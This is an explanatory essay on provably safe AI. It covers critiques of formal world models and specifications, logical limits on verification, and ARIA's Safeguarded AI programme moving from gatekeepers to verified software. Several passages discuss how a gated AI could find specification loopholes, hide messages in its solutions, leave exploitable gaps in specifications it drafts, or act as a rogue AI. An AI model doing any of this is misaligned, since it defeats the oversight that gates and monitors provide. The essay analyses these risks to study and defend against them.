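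Ammann also narrows the claim, saying that the approach best suits well-understood fields that are not chaotic, such as the control of power grids and supply chains. It does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. With the claim narrowed this way, much of Dickson's argument still holds for biology and human behaviour, but a simple bound is often enough for engineered systems.

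Dickson's point about inspection also remains valid. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. A digital signature can show that someone vouched for a machine and that its software has not changed since, but not that the factory built the circuit as drawn, so the buyer has to inspect the machine or trust somebody who did.

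### Moving the problem into the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. He attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper but declined to be a co-author. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as one method among several, but objects that with the framework "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by listing their worries and working out why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

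Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least lets people audit those assumptions.

This is true, but it doesn't answer the point about how to spend the time. A threat model is also a written list of assumptions that anyone can audit. The formal version adds a machine check that the conclusion follows in every case the assumptions allow. That check is very useful when there are too many cases for people to go through, as in a computer chip, but it helps little when the doubt is whether the list of assumptions is complete. Finding missing assumptions is threat modelling, so the builders of a world model have to do it anyway.

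*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that auditing a formal model can't certify that it fully matches the world. Writing the model exposes assumptions and can narrow the gap between model and world. But certifying that no gap remains would require showing that the model includes every condition that could matter, and any list of those conditions is itself a model. The paper makes an exception for cases in which people set explicit limits on both what they want and the part of the world involved.

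Auditors will have more to do if AI writes the models, as the framework's supporters hope. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well language models could model games and open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical validity audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The AI-written models tended to add structure that the games lacked and to leave out expected structure in the open-ended situations. These were first attempts, and Ammann wants human experts to write the models with AI assistance. Still, AI now writes proofs with little effort, and the result fits Dickson's expectation that AI would help with proofs well before it solved the modelling.

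In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds added that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but switch to the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann's post is open to this criticism because it is concerned with AI systems that could manipulate people or improve themselves, but offers guarantees for things like power grids. Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow applications accumulate, and that secure infrastructure limits the damage a rogue AI can do. That is a good reason to secure infrastructure, but a company that wants to release a general-purpose assistant would still have no guarantee that the assistant is safe.

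Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that monitoring for anomalies would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This is too strong, because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions are true, and monitoring is meant to detect when they fail.

Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, had suggested several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds had already staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that the lock project would fail, a bet that makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. He wins if there is no verified design with three working copies by the end of 2026, or if someone later picks the lock. Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027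 and failed. A lock is about the most favourable physical case for such a proof, but one commenter still thought that defining "pick" would be a large part of the difficulty.

### One path or every path

Some critics think the world is too complex to model well enough even in principle, for instance because it is chaotic. Chaos rules out exact forecasts but not bounds on what will happen. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London a year from today, but we can safely assume it will be below 50 °C.

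Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more ambitiously, that if an AI can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, as in many of the worst scenarios, then it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

A verifier needs a more complete model of the world than a planner does. A planner needs only one path that works, and it can choose a path through the parts of the world it understands best and correct its course along the way. A verifier has to cover everything that might happen, including side effects that make no difference to the plan. Suppose a power grid has 500 possible points of attack, and a model has a 99.9% chance of being right about each one, independently of the others. An attacker who picks one point can be 99.9% confident that the model is right about it, but a defender who wants to prove the grid secure needs the model to be right about all 500,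 and the chance of that is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

Gating plans is easier than this defender's task, because a gate checks one proposed plan at a time and can refuse any that involves poorly modelled situations. The AI then has to find a plan whose relevant effects are all predictable, which a capable planner may often manage. But the gate still needs a model that people can trust, and an accurate model inside a neural network doesn't meet that need if nobody can read it. The 2024 paper concedes that accuracy and readability may conflict. An AI can also be dangerous without reliable plans, since it could cause a disaster by accident or succeed after many failed attempts.

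Planning also makes errors in a model more likely to matter. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines game rules that a language model has written as code. Developers accept the code once it correctly predicts every move in a sample of randomly played games. Random play mostly visits common positions early in the game, while a good planner seeks rare ones much later. The code can therefore pass the test and still be wrong about the positions the planner seeks. "Verified" here means tested, and a proof that the code matched the official rules would remove the problem. The physical world has no official rules to compare a model with, so people have to test models of it on samples too.

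One way to reduce the burden is to verify only a short way ahead. Ammann describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. Engineers first work out a recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can bring the system to safety. Before each step, a monitor checks that the advanced controller's next action will keep the system inside this region. If it might not, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible. Verifying a step or two at a time is then enough to keep the system safe indefinitely, if the short-range model is right. This answers Dickson's worry about short periods for machines that have a safe fallback, but not for irreversible actions, such as releasing an organism.

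### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, people must still decide what the specification should forbid. An AI behind a gate may be pursuing some other goal, and its search for the best way to achieve that goal can find gaps in the specification that no person would. Suppose a faulty definition of harm lets through one harmful plan in a million. Someone who tries a few harmful plans will probably never find the gap, but an AI that searches through a billion will find about a thousand that pass. If a hospital's rule is that no patient's recorded condition may get worse, an AI could comply by no longer keeping records. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this failure of proxies as Goodhart's law and accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is a strong planner.

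One reply is to keep specifications narrow. Ammann would specify which states a system must not enter, rather than human preferences as a whole. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves that an AI agent's actions obey a narrow rule at a boundary through which all of the agent's outside effects must pass, whatever the AI model's goals are. By design, the proof does not cover truthfulness or manipulation, because judging them requires interpreting what the output means. It also does not cover effects that bypass the boundary, such as direct network access or a hardware fault. Narrow rules therefore work well for harms that a program can detect.

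Conservative specifications forbid more than necessary. For example, one could require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world at all. Such a rule is easier to get right because it doesn't have to distinguish good influence from bad, but it blocks useful work. As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds asked the framework's supporters to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research on biological risks.

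Ammann uses a similar idea against an AI that hides a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that otherwise meets the specification. The gate could require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice among them can convey ten bits. This defence suits well-defined problems, but not tasks such as writing a report or designing a bridge, which have countless acceptable solutions.

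System-level specifications, such as the rule that a car must not touch any solid object, work when the harm is a physical event that the world model can predict. They don't help with bad medical advice, because the gate must allow or block the advice before the patient acts on it.

Each of these replies succeeds because it no longer requires a general definition of harm. Ammann accepts this limitation and describes the approach as safety engineering for powerful AI, without claiming that it captures everything people value.

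### Limits from logic

Other critics argue that logic rules out the guarantees. One argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI decision as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy the output must obey. The paper's theorem applies to any fixed formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

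The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one that proves such a statement for a given n, and print the x in it. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, the whole program is much shorter than n bits, so it is a shorter description of x than the system has proved possible.

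Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because what can't be proved is that a decision is complex, and a gate only has to prove that it complies. If the policy is that a message must contain an even number of ones, anyone can prove that a compliant message of a million random bits complies by counting its ones, even if the system can't prove that the bits are complex. More generally, Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that if a computation can settle a question case by case, then every true case has a proof in any theory with basic arithmetic. The theorem is also compatible with Hasan's own recommendation that each output come with its own certificate, which is what a gatekeeper requires.

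Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given theory when the requirement covers unlimited behaviour, for example that a program never leaks a password on any input, however long it runs. Many other programs can still be proved safe. Kang and Kim explain that the usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. In Ammann's two-controller design, "the system is in the recoverable region" is an invariant.

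Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out a verifier that is infallible, complete and tractable all at once. A gate avoids part of this problem because it does not have to be complete. It can give the AI an hour to supply a proof and block the action if none arrives, without deciding whether a proof exists. It therefore blocks some safe actions. Logic alone does not determine how many, and a gate that blocked every action would be useless even though it would never allow an unsafe one.

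Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system with a safety certificate will still be safe after it modifies itself. This is a good reason to require a new proof after every change. He argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, and that the supervisor would have the same problem. But a gate only has to check proofs about actions, which a small program can do, so the AI can modify itself freely as long as it can't alter or bypass the gate.

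Once the gate has a proof, there is still the question of whether it applies to the real system. Kang and Kim give four conditions for this:

- The verifier is sound, so it accepts only valid proofs.
- The theory is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- The mathematical definitions are adequate, so the formal statement of safety means what people mean by it.
- The schema is adequate. The schema links the model's symbols to the deployed system, for example by fixing which channels count as inputs, and it is adequate if the real system can do nothing that the model cannot.

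Consistency is enough for the second condition because an unsafe program always has a finite run that ends in a violation. If a theory proved such a program safe, the steps of that run would also give a proof in the theory that the program is unsafe, so the theory would be inconsistent. All proofs in a theory share the assumption that it is consistent, and logicians have studied that assumption for a century.

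The objections about harm concern the third condition, and those of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds mostly concern the fourth. The proof depends on both conditions but cannot establish either. Mathematicians also need adequate definitions, but they don't need a schema because they don't deploy their theorems. Engineers can reuse a checker, a theory and many definitions across proofs, but they must compare the schema with the real system each time they deploy a system, and attackers will make the same comparison.

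## Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2026: from gating AI to verifying software

The UK government is funding an attempt to build what the 2024 framework describes. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the £59m Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, the framework paper's first author. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run things like power grids if a machine first checked a proof about the AI's behaviour. By the end of 2026, ARIA was mainly asking teams to use AI to write software and prove it secure.

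### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, proposed requiring that the probability of an unsafe course of events be at most p% for every starting condition in an agreed set, which may be infinite. This is a stronger test than asking a model a finite list of questions. A system called a gatekeeper would enforce it.

Dalrymple planned to build the gatekeeper from copies of an existing frontier model, each trained further for one job:

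- Several copies question experts and go through papers and data, then propose additions to a world model of the setting.
- One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and drafts the safety specification. Human auditors review every change to the model or the specification, much as programmers review code.
- Another copy goes through a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that turns it into an autonomous system that is easy to verify.
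- A further copy searches for a proof certificate that the autonomous system meets the specification. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate, and the system goes into service only if it passes.

The thesis gives a sample specification in which the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing must stay below one in 10,000. Evaluating this means running the world model twice with the same chance events, once with the controller and once without. If a storm would have cut off a patient's power anyway, that harm does not count against the AI. If the AI reroutes power to save a thousand homes and a patient who would have been fine comes to harm, that harm counts in full. An AI that does nothing to stop a preventable disaster meets this specification, so a separate one has to define what the system should achieve.

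A checker can often verify a probability without simulating every possible future. Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes functions called supermartingales. In a simple version, the prover supplies a function that gives every state a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any state its expected value after the next step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the score of the starting state. For the same reason, a gambler who plays fair games and never borrows has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of turning £1 into £1,000. Finding such a function for a power grid is hard, and a neural network may have to learn it, but the checker only has to confirm that the function has these three properties under the world model.

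Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection. Sceptics said that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, so the Scaffolding area would build a language for models and specifications, along with the checker. They also said that a provably safe system couldn't compete economically, so the Machine Learning area would use simulation to train a controller that had a proven bound and still outperformed uncertified ones. The last objection was that nobody would use such a system, so the Applications area would get one into production at a real organisation.

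Dalrymple also hoped for an international agreement to use frontier AI only with quantitative guarantees. Governments and companies might agree to this if scientists worldwide came to accept that AI with such guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years, and could produce more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. Dalrymple modelled the agreement as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing course alone. Whether it holds depends on how long the players must wait and how much value they get while waiting.

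The applications work began with preparation. Nine UK teams were working in this area in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One funded team, SAILS, was led by the leaders of the start-up HASH and studied pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, SAILS interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, produced a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and delivered a tested list of the most promising uses. HASH is now working with industrial partners to build products.

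These could be used to build a world model and a specification. ARIA does not report that any AI has run a supply chain behind a gatekeeper, and the first phase was not meant to reach that stage. Dalrymple had planned for part-time teams to draft models by hand until tools from the other two areas were ready.

### Proofs become cheap

While these teams were interviewing experts, the effort needed to prove software correct was falling. Earlier proofs had taken years of work, as with seL4, the verified operating-system core that DARPA's red team failed to break out of. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, puts that work at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, since proof effort has tended to grow faster than a system's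 size.

A 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues measured how much of this work AI could take over. In the task, which they called "vericoding", a language model receives an already written formal specification and must produce code and a proof that the code meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. According to ARIA, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The rates probably differ partly because Dafny leaves much of the proving to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of the argument written out.

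In early 2026, the organisation that develops Lean moved from benchmark tasks to software that people use. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter by Nora Ammann in SoTA Letters, describes how the organisation's team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to port the compression library zlib to Lean. Nearly every computer contains a copy of zlib. The team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The proof covers the Lean version, so it protects only people who switch to that version.

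Companies have started to pay for such proofs. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports on Sequent, a London start-up whose chief executive, Charles Cooper, once accidentally introduced a bug into a compiler for cryptocurrency programs. In 2023, attackers used the bug to take more than $60m from the exchange Curve and other projects. Curve is now Sequent's first paying customer. For one type of pool on the exchange, Sequent's AI has proved a cap on what any user can take from depositors through any sequence of actions. A separate checker that uses no AI confirms each step of the proof. Curve can have the proof redone whenever its code changes, which would be expensive for specialists to do by hand.

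The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, certified in November 2026, ran to 17 million lines. The proof of the compiler CompCert took six person-years and ran to roughly 100,000 lines. Line counts are a crude measure, since AI may write a long proof where a person would find a short one. Still, it is now hard to argue that the difficulty of finding proofs holds Guaranteed Safe AI back.

### Why the Riemann hypothesis is easier to state than safety

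The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. A proof might be enormous, but the statement fits on one line, and mathematicians have used the concepts in it for more than a century. They can also test a formal definition of the zeta function by trying to prove familiar facts about it, since some of those facts would probably be false if the definition were wrong. A correct statement of the hypothesis stays correct because it doesn't refer to anything outside mathematics.

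A safety specification usually goes wrong by leaving something out, and a proof does not reveal the omission. For example, a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the zlib theorem without compressing anything. Users would notice that at once, but they might miss that the theorem covers only files the compressor produced, and not malformed files from an attacker. An engineer can state a second theorem about malformed files, but only after thinking of them.

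Harm is relatively easy to specify in Sequent's work for Curve because it is a sum of money that the program records. Even so, somebody has to choose the limit and translate it correctly. Sequent's engineers have a tool that accepts rules in plain language, such as that no user may withdraw more than their balance, but a proof is useful only if the formal version of the rule means the same thing. For an AI that manages a power grid or advises patients, the specification has to describe harm outside the computer, and critics of the framework had doubted from the start that anyone could do this well enough.

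### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give £18m to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explains why ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. The last four or five frontier models had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and many of the abilities that the award was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Dalrymple told colleagues that the selection would more likely than not end with no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer then suggested stopping it immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

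ARIA then dropped the next phase of applications, in which teams would have put gatekept AI in charge of physical systems, but let existing projects finish. The phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA said the pace of progress had proved this assumption wrong.

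Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped set up and run the programme, became its director. ARIA's new chief executive was Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, DARPA's programme to build verified software for vehicles such as helicopters and quadcopters.

In a second thesis from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gave two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected in the first thesis, so ARIA moved the £18m into tools for modelling and proof. International consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

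The first reason is convincing for proof search, given what general-purpose models did in the following months. It is less convincing for the other part of the cancelled work, training controllers that a verifier can certify. AI companies want models that are good at proofs, but they have less reason to make their own networks easy to verify. ARIA also dropped its planned test of whether a certified controller could outperform an uncertified one, so the programme still offers no answer to the sceptics' economic objection.

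The second reason changes the programme's purpose. Under the first thesis, gatekeepers would reduce the danger from AI because all sufficiently powerful actors had agreed to use them. Faster progress probably made that agreement harder to reach, because a company gives up more by waiting for a guarantee when unrestricted AI is already profitable.

### From the AI's conduct to its products

In the first plan, the theorem was that an AI put in charge of a particular power grid would cause an unsafe outcome with probability at most p%. In the second plan, the theorem is mostly about something the AI has made, rather than the AI itself. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send messages over the internet that once went through dedicated wires. An AI could write a firewall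 for these connections and prove that it drops every message without valid credentials. The proof would hold even if the AI had bad intentions, but it would not restrict what the AI did in its next task.

This is much closer to proof-carrying code than to a gate on AI. Its practical advantage is that a water company can install a verified firewall without waiting for AI developers or foreign governments to agree. The firewall works against a rogue AI as it would against any other attacker.

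The world model also becomes smaller. ARIA defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that work only by sending bits through wires, and argues that engineers can in principle describe all the ways such an attack could proceed. The definition excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers, or use information leaked through physical effects such as power consumption. ARIA cites an estimate that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the losses would remain even if every proof were perfect.

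Even within pure cyber, a program whose source code has been proved correct can still go wrong because of a fault in the compiler or the processor. Processor makers typically specify their chips' instructions in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two chips behave differently. ARIA wants teams to extend proofs from source code to the compiled program and eventually to the hardware, which would leave fewer assumptions for an attacker to exploit.

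The £18m is going towards open-source tools for large groups of AI agents. Ammann describes a shared database that would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, so that thousands of agents could build on each other's results without having to trust each other. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions in the specifications. As AI takes over the proofs, people mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions.

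Ammann acknowledges that the new approach depends partly on how aligned and reliable AI systems are, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A checker catches a false proof, but it can't make an uncooperative AI do useful work, and an AI that helps to write specifications could leave gaps in them that it could exploit. The original gatekeeper's specifications could have had such gaps too, because copies of a frontier model would have drafted them. But the gatekeeper would at least have required a proof of safety before a powerful AI could act on the equipment it controlled.

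The programme has not completely abandoned that idea. Its second thesis still lists controllers for physical systems, with a monitor and a backup, as later applications, and the new cybersecurity projects aim partly to contain AI agents. *Containment Verification*, also from May 2026, fits this line of work because it proves properties of the boundary around an agent without verifying the agent itself.

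### The position in December 2026

ARIA chose cybersecurity because AI was making attacks cheaper. The call for proposals cites Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Defenders can use the same models to find and patch bugs, but Ammann points out in SoTA Letters that they also have to get each patch installed on old systems that cannot easily be switched off. A proof that rules out a whole class of bugs would spare defenders much of the work of finding and patching them before attackers exploit them.

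By early December, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. According to the programme page, they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page does not name the projects or report any results.

Under the call, each "blue team" builds and verifies a system for six weeks, against a declared specification and list of threats. An independent red team, which has been able to watch the work, then spends a week trying to break the system. In the eighth week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees with ARIA on its next target. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so a team that started on time would have finished one cycle by late October and been near the end of its second round of building in early December.

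The budgets reflect a shift in the cost of proof from labour to computing. ARIA expected a blue team to have two to four people and to receive £2.5m to £3.5m, of which it could spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. About eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could take £1.6m, around half of a typical budget. The team would put in 2.5 to 5 person-years of work, compared with 27 for seL4.

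Red-teaming tests the assumptions behind the proofs. ARIA warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit real attacks, and that the trusted parts of a system may not behave as expected. If the red team breaks into a system with a valid proof, the break will show which of these went wrong, and the blue team can correct it in the next cycle. This is a sensible response to critics who wanted more attention to the assumptions. But while the HACMS red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt quadcopter, ARIA's has only one week per cycle to test every team's system, although it can use AI and prepare while the teams are building.

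ARIA is still accepting proposals from blue teams and reviews them in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed a cut-off of 31 October 2026. In early December, ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, did not yet give dates for the next batch. Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity projects run until the end of November 2027, and the programme is due to finish a month later.
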